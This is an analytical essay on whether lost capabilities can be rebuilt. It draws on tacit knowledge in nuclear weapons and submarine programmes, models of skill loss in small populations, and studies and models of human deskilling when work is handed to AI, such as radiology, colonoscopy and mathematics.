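Suppose a health ministry wants to rebuild radiologists' ability to read scans without AI over fifteen years. If it funds the programme through a yearly grant, the grant must be renewed fourteen times. If each renewal again has a 90 per cent chance of success, the programme has a 23 per cent chance of running without a break. If the ministry instead requires radiologists to do a minimum number of unaided readings to keep their licences, the requirement would continue unless a later government acted to end it. Hospitals would still bear a cost every year, and would lobby against the rule if that cost was high. Recovery would also depend on radiologists continuing to practise, unlike the breakdown of CFCs, which needs no further effort.

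A legislature can also reverse the default before a loss occurs. If it allows an agency to use AI for certain decisions for only five years, the agency has to win a new vote to continue, and people who want human officials to decide again only have to block the renewal. This works only if the agency has kept enough trained staff to make the decisions when the permission ends.

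## Loss of the knowledge needed to rebuild

The third criterion asks whether the knowledge needed for restoration survives, in trained staff or anywhere else.

A society can lose the knowledge needed to rebuild without anyone deciding to give it up. Orders stop for a few years, experienced staff retire one at a time, and managers discover the gap only when they need the work done again. A government that spends its reconstruction fund on something else knows it has done so and can borrow to replace the money, but it can buy back lost knowledge only from someone who still has it. If nobody does, it can only fund an attempt at rediscovery, which may fail.

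### Written, tacit and organisational knowledge

*Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi's definitions of explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can store and copy it by impersonal means such as drawings, recipes and computer files. Tacit knowledge is know-how that nobody has fully written down, and perhaps nobody can. People pass it on by working together.

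The shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness built nearly all of Britain's nuclear submarines from drawings that contained little detail. Its workers relied heavily on tacit knowledge, gained over years, to decide how to build what the drawings showed, so someone with only the complete set of drawings would not have known how to build a submarine.

Organisational knowledge is spread across the members of a group. It includes which supplier's valves pass inspection, who has to approve a change, and in what order hundreds of people must do their work. An organisation can lose this knowledge when its employees leave for different jobs and no longer work together, even if all of them are alive and well.

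### Could the world forget how to build nuclear weapons?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if designers stopped designing nuclear weapons and trained no successors, the weapons would in an important though qualified sense have been uninvented, contrary to the common view that this is impossible. A state that wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the technology and could not just copy it.

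Some of the evidence comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. According to an article in The Independent, its physicists expected the hard part to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought bomb design was too simple. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

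Later programmes also took years, even with help. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviets did not test their copy until 1949. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, more than five years after deciding to build one, although several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. These dates are weaker evidence than they look, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium. Weapon designers gave more direct evidence in interviews with MacKenzie and Spinardi. They said that their computer models were only approximations, and that learning when to trust them took years of working with experienced colleagues.

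Rebuilding a lost technology may be easier than inventing it. The physicists of 1943 did not know whether a nuclear bomb would work, whereas anyone trying now knows that it will, knows roughly how, and has far better computers. In its Nth Country Experiment in the 1960s, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory tested how much a newcomer's later start would help by asking a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources. Within about three years they had produced a design that the laboratory's experts reportedly judged workable. However, they did not have to build it, and when they proposed an experiment, the experts told them how it would have turned out.

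MacKenzie and Spinardi allow for much of this, since they claimed that rearming would resemble reinvention, not that it would be impossible. The loss of tacit knowledge would therefore add delay and uncertainty to the other obstacles. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, likewise treats this loss as one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, alongside dismantling its materials and institutions.

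### Fogbank

The United States has had to recover the knowledge needed to make Fogbank, a classified material used in some of its nuclear warheads. Workers at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s. In the 1990s the government closed and dismantled the facilities, except for a pilot plant that could make small quantities. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, needed Fogbank again to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried on submarines. By then almost all the expert staff had retired or left, and there were few records of how they had made it, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

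NNSA knew this was one of the programme's biggest risks and made a sensible plan to open a new plant by March 2005, leaving at least two years to relearn the process. It would practise in the pilot plant in the meantime and also look into a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late. Work at the pilot plant stopped after 2003 because NNSA had moved the money elsewhere, and it only partly resumed. NNSA also dropped the substitute early on, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again.

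In March 2007 staff found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went to fixing the production problems, $23 million to developing the substitute after all, and $24 million to keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby for a year, partly so that its technicians would not lose their skills.

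The staff had rebuilt the Fogbank process from historical records, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on a Los Alamos journal article. That article, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009), explains that the rebuilt process went wrong because modern purification removed an essential impurity found in one of the original ingredients. The workers of the 1980s had not known that the impurity mattered, so even perfect records would not have preserved that fact.

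In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA said it had never lost the recipe for Fogbank and that the departure of experienced staff had only complicated the job of building a new plant. The claim about the recipe may be true if "recipe" means the written instructions, but those instructions were not enough to make the material.

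The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that GAO had found bad management, not a lack of expertise. The dates partly support this. NNSA had expected relearning to take about two years, and it was producing Fogbank successfully by spring 2008, about two years after the new plant opened. The one-year delay therefore came mainly from opening the plant late. The lost knowledge was recoverable, but relearning it took a rich and highly motivated state two years in a finished plant, and about eight years passed between the decision to restart and reliable production.

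### British submarines before the Astute

Britain lost a much larger body of know-how between two classes of submarine. It had built nuclear submarines almost continuously since 1959. The government ordered the first three Astute-class boats in March 1997, almost 20 years after the previous class, the Vanguard, was designed. The end of the Cold War had led ministers to abandon one ambitious design and start again on a cheaper one. Employment at the Barrow shipyard had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. RAND, an American research organisation, reviewed the programme for the Ministry of Defence in 2011 and found that neither the ministry nor the industry had foreseen how much the gap would harm them.

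The submarine programme had lost expertise in design, supply, testing and oversight. Many designers had retired or changed careers, and those who remained were also working on surface ships, which are much simpler. Many approved suppliers had left the industry, so parts the planners had expected to reuse from older submarines were no longer available. When the first Astute was ready for testing, the yard had not tested the first boat of a new class for almost 17 years. Meanwhile, the government was cutting its technical staff, assuming they would move to private firms, but many retired or changed fields. The ministry had kept 50 people at the yard to oversee the Vanguard but left only four for the Astute.

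By 2009 the first boat was 57 months late, and its estimated cost was £1.35 billion, or 53 per cent, above the original contract price. Lost knowledge explains only part of this. The ministry had given design authority to a company that had never designed a submarine, along with some 13,000 technical requirements, several of which conflicted. The design team worked near London, far from the yard. The company had also agreed to a price below the ministry's own estimate, so a realistic contract would have included some of the extra cost. RAND does not say how much each cause added.

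The programme began to recover after 2003, when the ministry arranged help from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. About a hundred of its designers and managers worked on the Astute, a dozen of them at Barrow. They set up the design software, helped produce the detailed drawings and taught the yard's staff newer ways to assemble a hull. One eventually became the project's director. The Royal Navy commissioned the first boat in August 2010, thirteen years after the contract.

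Britain could buy the knowledge back because an ally had gone on building submarines and was willing to help. The ministry needed a formal agreement with the US government, which could have refused. Britain also still had some of the missing experience at home. Staff at the Plymouth dockyard refuelled and overhauled its nuclear submarines, but they now worked for a different company, and nobody brought them in to help test the new boat.

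RAND advises countries to estimate the cost of relearning and include it when deciding whether to let such a gap open. It does not conclude that they must always avoid one, since building submarines they don't need would also be expensive.

### Scientists and laboratories

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) gives a better idea of how much people matter relative to equipment. It measures the output of physics, chemistry and mathematics departments in Germany and Austria from the 1920s to 1980 by what their scientists published, and uses two shocks that had little to do with how promising a department was. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists, so some departments lost many of their staff and others lost none. During the war, Allied bombs destroyed the buildings of some departments and missed others.

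| Loss | Effect on output in the short run | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of a department's scientists | fell by 0.2 standard deviations | still visible in 1980 |
| 10% of its buildings | fell by 0.05 standard deviations | gone by 1961 |

Losing a tenth of the scientists initially did about four times as much damage as losing a tenth of the buildings, and the damage outlasted the careers of almost everyone who had worked there at the time. Dismissing the most eminent scientists did much more harm than dismissing others, because eminent scientists attract other good ones. This fits Mill's view that a society recovers if its people survive.

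The scientific knowledge survived, because many of the dismissed scientists continued their work in Britain or the United States and their papers stayed in German libraries. But the departments lost the ability to attract and train people of the same quality. Half a century of posts and salaries did not restore that ability, which suggests that organisational knowledge can be hard to replace even when written knowledge is freely available.

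Equipment can also contain knowledge. In *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) studied about a hundred fires, floods and similar accidents at research institutions in Europe and North America. They matched each affected laboratory head with a similar scientist elsewhere, giving a sample of 488. The affected scientists published 16 per cent less on average, and after 20 years they had still not caught up.

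The lasting harm came from losing things the scientists had made themselves, such as instruments and specially bred animals. Scientists who lost only equipment they could buy again recovered within about two years. Self-made tools take years of trial and error to develop, and a scientist who loses them may have to repeat that work. After a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2002, one scientist estimated that the destroyed genetic strains had taken 14 years to develop and might take as long to replace. Baruffaldi and Gaessler suggest that the bombed departments Waldinger studied may have recovered by renovating or hiring new people, even if some of their scientists never did.

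### How many learners a skill needs

A skill can also decline without dismissals or physical destruction. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich modeled this in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most end up less skilled, but a few surpass that person through luck or talent. A larger group of learners is more likely to include at least one who does.

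Let α be the amount by which a typical copy falls short, β the spread of the copies around that typical result, and N the number of learners. With the bell-like but lopsided distribution that Henrich assumed, the average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from having many attempts to choose the next model from. The two balance when

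N = e^(α/β − 0.577)

Below this number the skill declines. The ratio α/β measures how hard the skill is to copy.

| Difficulty of copying (α/β) | Learners needed to keep the skill |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 80 |
| 7 | about 600 |
| 9 | about 4,500 |
| 10 | about 12,400 |

A population of 4,000 would keep the two easier skills and slowly lose the two harder ones. If it shrank to 400, it would lose the skill rated 9 nearly twenty times as fast.

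Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than ten thousand years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island had roughly 4,000 inhabitants and one of the simplest sets of tools anthropologists have described. Earlier Tasmanians had made bone tools and eaten fish, but both largely disappear from the archaeological record between about 4,000 and 3,500 years ago. Henrich argues that isolation left too few learners to maintain the more difficult skills.

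Many archaeologists doubt that Tasmanians lost skills because their population was too small to maintain them. Tasmanians may have stopped fishing because seals and shellfish gave them more food for less work, and may then have had less use for bone tools. Some of the mainland tools they lacked spread across Australia only after the rising sea had cut Tasmania off, so Tasmanians never had them. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006) that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends more on environmental risk than on population size. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen and colleagues (2016) objected that the model behind the population claim requires learners to find and copy the best practitioner, whereas children in small societies learn mostly from their parents and other relatives. If everyone copies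 their own parents, a larger population does not help in the same way.

The long delay between Tasmania's isolation and the disappearance of bone tools does not count strongly against Henrich's model, which predicts a very slow decline when a population is only slightly too small to maintain a skill. But archaeologists cannot easily tell whether people forgot a skill or no longer wanted it, so Tasmania is weak evidence for accidental loss.

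The mechanism has better support from the laboratory. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (Derex et al., 2013), groups of different sizes learned to make virtual tools in a computer game, and the larger groups were better at preserving the complex tool.

The numbers in the table do not apply to a modern profession, which has textbooks and examinations. But the formula still implies that each reduction of one in α/β cuts the number of learners needed by nearly two-thirds. Better teaching and records can therefore make up for a shrinking profession, at least until it has too few people left to teach.

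### A four-part test

An assessor can judge whether enough knowledge survives by looking for four things, each of which needs a strict definition.

*Living practitioners* are people who have done the work recently enough to do it again, and who are willing and allowed to teach it, so a retired expert bound by secrecy does not count. A *working example* is a surviving product, tool or plant that a newcomer can study and compare with their own attempts. *Records tested by outsiders* are instructions that someone who never worked with the original team has followed successfully. A *training route still in use* is one through which a beginner has become competent in the last few years, which excludes a syllabus that a college lists but nobody takes.

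| | Fogbank in 2000 | British submarines in 1997 | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living practitioners | Almost all gone | Some at home, many more in the United States | Bring them in from elsewhere, or rediscover the skill by trial and error |
| Working example | Old warheads and a pilot plant | Submarines in service | Practitioners can usually make another |
| Records tested by outsiders | Few records | Drawings that relied on the builders' experience | Practitioners can write them and watch outsiders try them |
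| Training route in use | None | Interrupted | Restart it while practitioners can still teach |

Practitioners matter most because they can supply any of the other three, as the last column shows. Those three are much less reliable for replacing practitioners. A record contains only what its writers knew to be important, as the Fogbank impurity showed, and a finished object does not always reveal how it was made.

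Once the practitioners are gone, the chances of rediscovery depend on whether newcomers can tell when they have succeeded. Heather Coleman could compare her clay pipes with old ones and try again. NNSA staff could test each batch of Fogbank and see that it was wrong. A state that had given up nuclear weapons could not easily check a new design without an explosive test that other countries would detect. If a working example exists and failures are quick and inexpensive to detect, the loss is probably recoverable, though slowly. Without practitioners, examples or any means of checking, the loss is very likely to be practically irreversible, however much money is available. Reviving a language from written sources depends on a similar condition.

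Missing records are the easiest gap to fill if someone does it early. The best time for outsiders to test the instructions is while the experts are still working and can see which step the outsiders got wrong. The outsiders should use their own suppliers and equipment, since a test with the original materials would not have exposed the role of the impurity.

When a profession has stopped training newcomers, the deadline for restarting is easy to miss because it falls well before the last experts retire. Suppose the last ten experts will all retire in 15 years, and a newcomer needs ten years beside an expert to become competent. Training must then start within five years. If each expert can train two people, the profession will have at most 20 fully trained successors when the experts leave. Trainees also need real work to practise on, so the deadline may come sooner for a skill such as reading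 scans, once a hospital has handed most of that work to AI.

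## Whether skills handed over to AI can be relearned

Most radiologists who now read scans with AI first learned to read them without it. If their hospital needed them to work unaided again, they would have to relearn the skill, while younger colleagues who trained with AI might have to learn it for the first time. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling from "never-skilling", the failure to develop an ability because AI does the work that would have taught it.

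Most studies of either problem measure how much worse people perform when the AI is taken away. Restoration time depends on how quickly they improve once they start practising again, and researchers have hardly measured that.

### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using an AI detector in late 2021. Each doctor had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres then switched the detector on for some days and off for others.

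In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The centres assigned AI days and non-AI days at random, but they could not randomise the comparison between the two periods, which differed in more than the use of AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity, and the centres did almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, so rushed examinations may explain some of the fall. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient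 hardly changed.

Another figure is hard to explain by loss of skill alone. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, fewer than before they had AI. That difference could be chance, but if it is real, the workload or the mix of patients had probably changed too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

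A Norwegian trial comes closest to testing whether skills recover. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted the patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

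| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after they stopped using AI than before they started. When their unaided work was measured, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may therefore be temporary.

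That is plausible, but the trial cannot confirm it. It did not measure unaided performance during the AI phase, so nobody knows whether the Norwegian doctors lost any skill to regain. The experienced ones found no more polyps with AI than without it and may never have relied on it. Their results are also compatible with a lasting fall to about 23 per cent. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

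### Learning with an assistant

The evidence from learners is stronger because researchers can randomly assign which of them use AI. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave high school students in Turkey one of two GPT-4 assistants for part of their mathematics course, either one that worked like ordinary ChatGPT or a tutor that gave hints but withheld the answers. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, covers nearly a thousand students and reports that their practice work improved by 48 per cent with the ordinary assistant and 127 per cent with the tutor. When the students then worked alone, those who had used the ordinary assistant scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had AI. The tutor largely prevented this harm.

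*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect after sessions of 10 to 15 minutes. In the first experiment, people practised fractions with or without GPT-5 and then solved three problems alone. Those who had used AI solved 57 per cent of them, and the others 74 per cent. Part of that gap may come from the screening, which people who could not do fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. A second experiment tested everyone beforehand and found a smaller gap, with AI users solving 71 per cent and the others 77 per cent. Participants who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. Participants chose how to use the AI, so these two groups may have differed in other ways.

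In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 participants solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which some could accept a small penalty in exchange for a correct AI hint. The number of objects participants placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 when the penalty was larger and 1.32 when it was smaller, although the differences are only suggestive in so small a sample. The time people spent thinking before they asked for help predicted their improvement better than how often they asked. People's scores with AI also overestimated how well they did afterwards without it.

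Some experiments find harm, but in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants who had used AI for a work task did no worse on questions about it afterwards, and the less educated ones did slightly better. However, the questions covered only that task, so they did not test whether participants could do a new one.

These experiments mostly show people learning less than they would have without AI, so they provide little evidence about whether experts can regain an old skill. None followed participants through a period of renewed practice. To test recovery properly, researchers would first have to show that AI users had lost a skill, then take the AI away and test the same people repeatedly over several months, alongside a group that had never used it. The restoration time would be how long the former AI users took to catch up with that group.

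*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls deskilling the most straightforward harm of its kind to treat in principle, because the learner can resume the practice that AI displaced. It is sensible to expect practice to restore the skill, especially in people who were once good at the task. Hermann Ebbinghaus showed in 1885 that relearning forgotten material takes less time than learning it did, but nobody has yet measured how much time a radiologist would save when relearning a skill.

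### A model in which skill collapses

Without such measurements, *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) uses a mathematical model of how people lose and regain skills they delegate to AI. It concludes that a society that had delegated skills for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover them.

Let H be human skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and D the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. Skill changes at the rate

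dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The part before the minus sign represents learning. Its speed depends on the learning rate, α, and the share of tasks people still do themselves, 1 − D. The factor 1 − H slows learning as people approach mastery. The factor H + ε speeds up learning for people who already have some skill, and ε, which Park and colleagues set at 0.01, lets people with no skill learn slowly. The last part, βHD, represents forgetting, which is faster when people delegate more and have more skill to lose.

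In the simulations, α is 0.05 and β is 0.03 per time step. If people with a skill of 0.8 delegate half their tasks, they gain about 0.004 per step through practice and lose 0.012 through disuse, so their skill falls.

A second equation describes delegation:

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

K is the AI's capability, measured on the same scale as human skill, H. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are (K > H), with strength γ, and when others around them delegate, with strength δ. Those who delegate become less skilled, which gives them more reason to delegate.

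The model has two stable states. In one, people keep their full skill and delegate nothing (H = 1, D = 0). In the other, they have lost the skill and delegate everything (H = 0, D = 1). A population between these states drifts towards one of them, depending on which side of a dividing line it starts on.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps at different levels of K. Average skill stayed above 0.80 as long as K was below 0.80, but it fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85, to 0.16 at 0.90 and to 0.05 at 0.95. The drop was steepest near 0.85, and other settings moved that threshold to between about 0.82 and 0.92. The threshold is below 1 because random variation pushes some simulated people across the dividing line early. In the equations without that variation, the skilled state remains stable until K reaches 1.

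To estimate K for real systems, Park and colleagues divided AI scores on four professional tests by those of human experts. The ratio was 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, so by this measure AI passed the threshold years ago. The researchers acknowledge that such tests may overstate how well AI does real work, and they describe the threshold as a hypothesis because no one has observed the sudden collapse that the model predicts.

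### How long relearning takes in the model

The claim that recovery would take centuries can be checked against the model's own equation. If people stop using AI altogether, D is 0, the forgetting term disappears, and the time needed to climb from a skill of H₀ to H₁ is

t = ln[(H₁ + ε)(1 − H₀) / ((1 − H₁)(H₀ + ε))] / (α(1 + ε))

When ε is 0.01, skill takes about 4.6/α steps to rise from 0 to one half, and about 0.83/α steps to rise from 0.3 to one half. Park and colleagues instead give the recovery time scale as 1/(αε), which is 100/α steps. They say in their supplement that reaching one half from 0 would take about 2,000 steps, but the equation gives 92.

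The figure of 2,000 seems to come from assuming that learning stays as slow as it is at the start. Skill at first grows by only αε, or 0.0005, per step, but each gain makes the next one faster. Elsewhere in the paper, Park and colleagues report a recovery time of 77.8 steps for the same ε, which is almost exactly what the equation gives for skill to rise from 0.01 to 0.5.

The simulations do not fix the length of a step, so 92 steps could be a short or a long time. The only estimate of α from real data comes from Park and colleagues, who fitted the model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using the spread of the internet as a stand-in for delegation. They obtained an α of 0.013, apparently per year. At that rate, recovery from nothing to one half would take about 350 years.

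This is a weak basis for a forecast. Nearly all the scores date from before ChatGPT, and internet access is a poor measure of how much thinking pupils delegate. Curriculum changes, migration and the pandemic also affected scores. The average for rich countries fell gradually from 500 to 472, with no collapse or recovery. Park and colleagues could not tell from that average alone whether α was 0.0001 or 0.1.

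The estimate also implies that pupils learn very little at school. On the model's scale, the average pupil in 2003 had a skill of about 0.64. To reach that level from zero in ten years of schooling, a child would need an α of about 0.5 per year, some 40 times the fitted value. The fitted value probably reflects how slowly national averages change rather than how fast people can learn.

| | α = 0.05 per step (simulations) | α = 0.013 per year (school scores) | α = 0.5 per year (a pupil's pace) |
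|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to one half | 92 steps | 350 years | 9 years |
| From 0.3 to one half | 17 steps | 64 years | under 2 years |
| Stated scale, 1/(αε) | 2,000 steps | 7,700 years | 200 years |

Unlike a pupil, a society that had completely lost a skill might have no teachers. The obstacle to recovery would then be the lack of practitioners, as it was for Fogbank, and keeping a few of them would remove it. Even partial skill helps, as the second row of the table shows. At any learning rate, people who still have a skill of 0.3 reach a skill of 0.5 over five times as fast as people starting from nothing.

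Recovery can also fail because people keep delegating. With the simulation's values, people who permanently delegate half their tasks settle at a skill of about 0.41, and those who delegate four-fifths settle below 0.01. The model is much more convincing about this obstacle than about slow relearning. These people could recover within a reasonable time if they stopped using the AI, but they have a reason to keep using it, because it is better at the task than they are. Stopping would also mean losing its other benefits.

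Required practice is a partial remedy. In simulations with K at 0.9, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks unaided raised average skill from 0.16 to 0.31. Park and colleagues correctly describe this as a 92 per cent increase, but 0.31 is still less than a third of full skill. Requiring two-fifths raised average skill to 0.53.

### Fewer beginners

Experienced workers can fall back on what they learned before AI, but someone has to replace them when they retire. In many professions, beginners learn by doing simple work under supervision, and AI can now do much of that work.

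Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Critics challenged the first version of these findings as soon as it appeared in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Employers may also have hired fewer young people in these occupations for reasons the comparison cannot rule out, such as a slump that hit technology firms harder than others.

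Even if AI caused the whole gap, a fall of that size would shrink a profession without ending it. Suppose a profession has 900 experts with 30-year careers, and each year 30 retire and 30 beginners replace them. If recruitment drops by 19 per cent and stays there, about 24 beginners join each year, and after 30 years the profession has about 730 experts. That is enough to teach the next generation, provided beginners still become experts.

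The number of jobs does not show whether skills handed over to AI can be relearned. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which beginners pick up tacit knowledge by working beside experts, and the best experts each teach several beginners. In this model, automating entry-level work raises output immediately. But if it also moves beginners away from the best experts, good practice spreads more slowly and later growth is lower, even when the number of entry-level jobs stays the same.

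Beginners may also learn less from the same work when they use AI. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those who worked with AI understood the concepts less well afterwards and were worse at reading and debugging code, particularly if they had used the AI passively. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. An assessor should therefore count how many beginners learn to do the work unaided each year, rather than how many juniors a profession employs.

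### Proofs that nobody understands

Mathematicians could lose understanding of a field while its stock of results grows. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, and computers can check the proofs line by line. People can therefore know that a theorem is true even if no one can explain why.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, calls for action on the challenges AI poses to research. The number theorist Michael Harris, who co-wrote it, describes the primary goal of mathematics as expanding human understanding in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026). Twenty-five Fields medalists, including Terence Tao, made a similar argument in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* in September 2026. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but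 said that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding.

Whether this is a loss depends on what mathematics is for. An engineer who needs a correct formula loses nothing if only a computer can follow the proof. But if the aim is to preserve human understanding, a checked proof cannot replace it.

Mathematical skills handed over to AI should be easier to relearn than most. A complete proof gives students a working example to study, and a computer can check each attempt to simplify it within minutes. But relearning would still require mathematicians with enough training to read the proof, and they normally get that training by struggling with easier problems, which AI can also solve.

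### AI as the teacher

An AI that has taken over a skill could teach it to anyone who wants to learn, even after the last human expert has retired. In Park and colleagues' model, a good AI teacher would raise ε, the capacity to learn from nothing. If ε rose from 0.01 to 0.25, the time needed for skill to climb from 0 to one half would fall from 4.6/α to 1.4/α.

Some evidence suggests that AI can teach practical skills. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, surgical trainees practised stitching kidney wounds with a robot while AI showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. They did better than the control group even in sessions without the guidance, and were ahead on six key measures in the final test. Results for chatbots are less impressive so far. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that assistants that withhold answers can keep people from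 falling behind, but that studies had not yet shown them to work better than practice without AI.

AI could help people relearn skills they have handed over to it, as long as it is available and trustworthy. A hospital that wants its radiologists to be better at reading scans could use its AI to train them. But people often want unaided skill in case the AI fails, and then it may not be available to teach them. If a cyberattack or a dispute with the supplier shut the system down, the hospital could use an offline copy on its own computers. If an outage also disabled those computers, the hospital would have to rely on people who already knew how to do the work.

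An offline copy of an AI does not help people relearn a skill if the AI is suspect. Radiologists checking whether a system misses tumours cannot safely learn from it what a tumour looks like, since they might learn its mistakes too. They would need evidence that does not depend on the AI, such as old scans whose diagnoses surgeons or pathologists later confirmed. With enough of these scans, a learner could find out which of the AI's lessons were wrong, even without a human expert. Few fields have such an archive, and it is much harder to build one for decisions whose results take decades to appear or when people disagree about which decisions were good.

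An AI's knowledge could also go stale. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) discusses a model in which a doctor who works through a difficult case helps the patient and adds a little to the profession's shared knowledge. AI gives the patient an answer but adds nothing to that knowledge. As doctors make less effort, the shared knowledge shrinks and the AI, which draws on it, becomes less reliable. In the model, this collapse happens only if people cut their effort sharply once AI meets their immediate needs. The assumption that AI adds no knowledge is already wrong in mathematics, but it may hold for longer in fields where new knowledge comes from examining patients or repairing machines.

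An AI that can do a task may not be able to teach it. It may find tumours reliably but give explanations that do not help a beginner find them, just as an expert shipbuilder may be unable to write down what the drawings leave out. A hospital can test this by having a few beginners learn from the AI alone and then having experienced radiologists examine them on new scans. It has to do so while it still employs radiologists who can read scans unaided.

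## Loss of people and groups motivated to restore

Under the fourth criterion, an assessor looks for a *restoring actor*, meaning a person, group or state that wants to reverse a loss and has some power to do so. A hospital could have the money, time and archive of old scans it needs to retrain its radiologists, and still never do it because nobody in charge wants to.

A loss can persist when people lack either the means or the motivation to reverse it. The villagers of Kisarawe want their water back but cannot dig out the swamp. South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them around 1990 and kept much of the highly enriched uranium, so it could have rearmed more cheaply than most states. But the white-minority government that had wanted the weapons lost power in 1994, and no government since has tried to rebuild them.

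Ritchie's account of "unmaking" a weapons complex covers both capability and intent. Removing materials and skills reduces a state's capability to rearm. A change in what the weapons mean to people can weaken the state's intent, because fewer people will want the bomb back if officials and voters no longer see it as a source of safety or prestige. Cliff and colleagues' five-level scale measures only capability, so it would rate South Africa as much closer to rearming than it is.

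### Wish and power in different hands

Pols and Romijn, following Iris Marion Young, observed that a society may have no one to reverse a loss because the people who want to reverse it are not the people who can. Young's main example was the global clothing industry. Sweatshop workers would gain most from changing it but have little power to do so, while the big brands and their customers could change it but benefit from the low prices. In Kilwa, the district government might have defended the villagers' claim to their land, but it had taken most of the money from the lease.

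The people who gain from a loss are often easier to organise than those who suffer it, even when they gain less than the others lose. Suppose a change costs each of 10,000 villagers $100 a year and earns one company $600,000 a year. The villagers lose $1 million a year, so reversing the change would leave people better off overall. But the company would spend up to $600,000 a year to prevent that. If one villager in twenty gives $100 to a campaign and the rest leave it to others, the campaign has $50,000.

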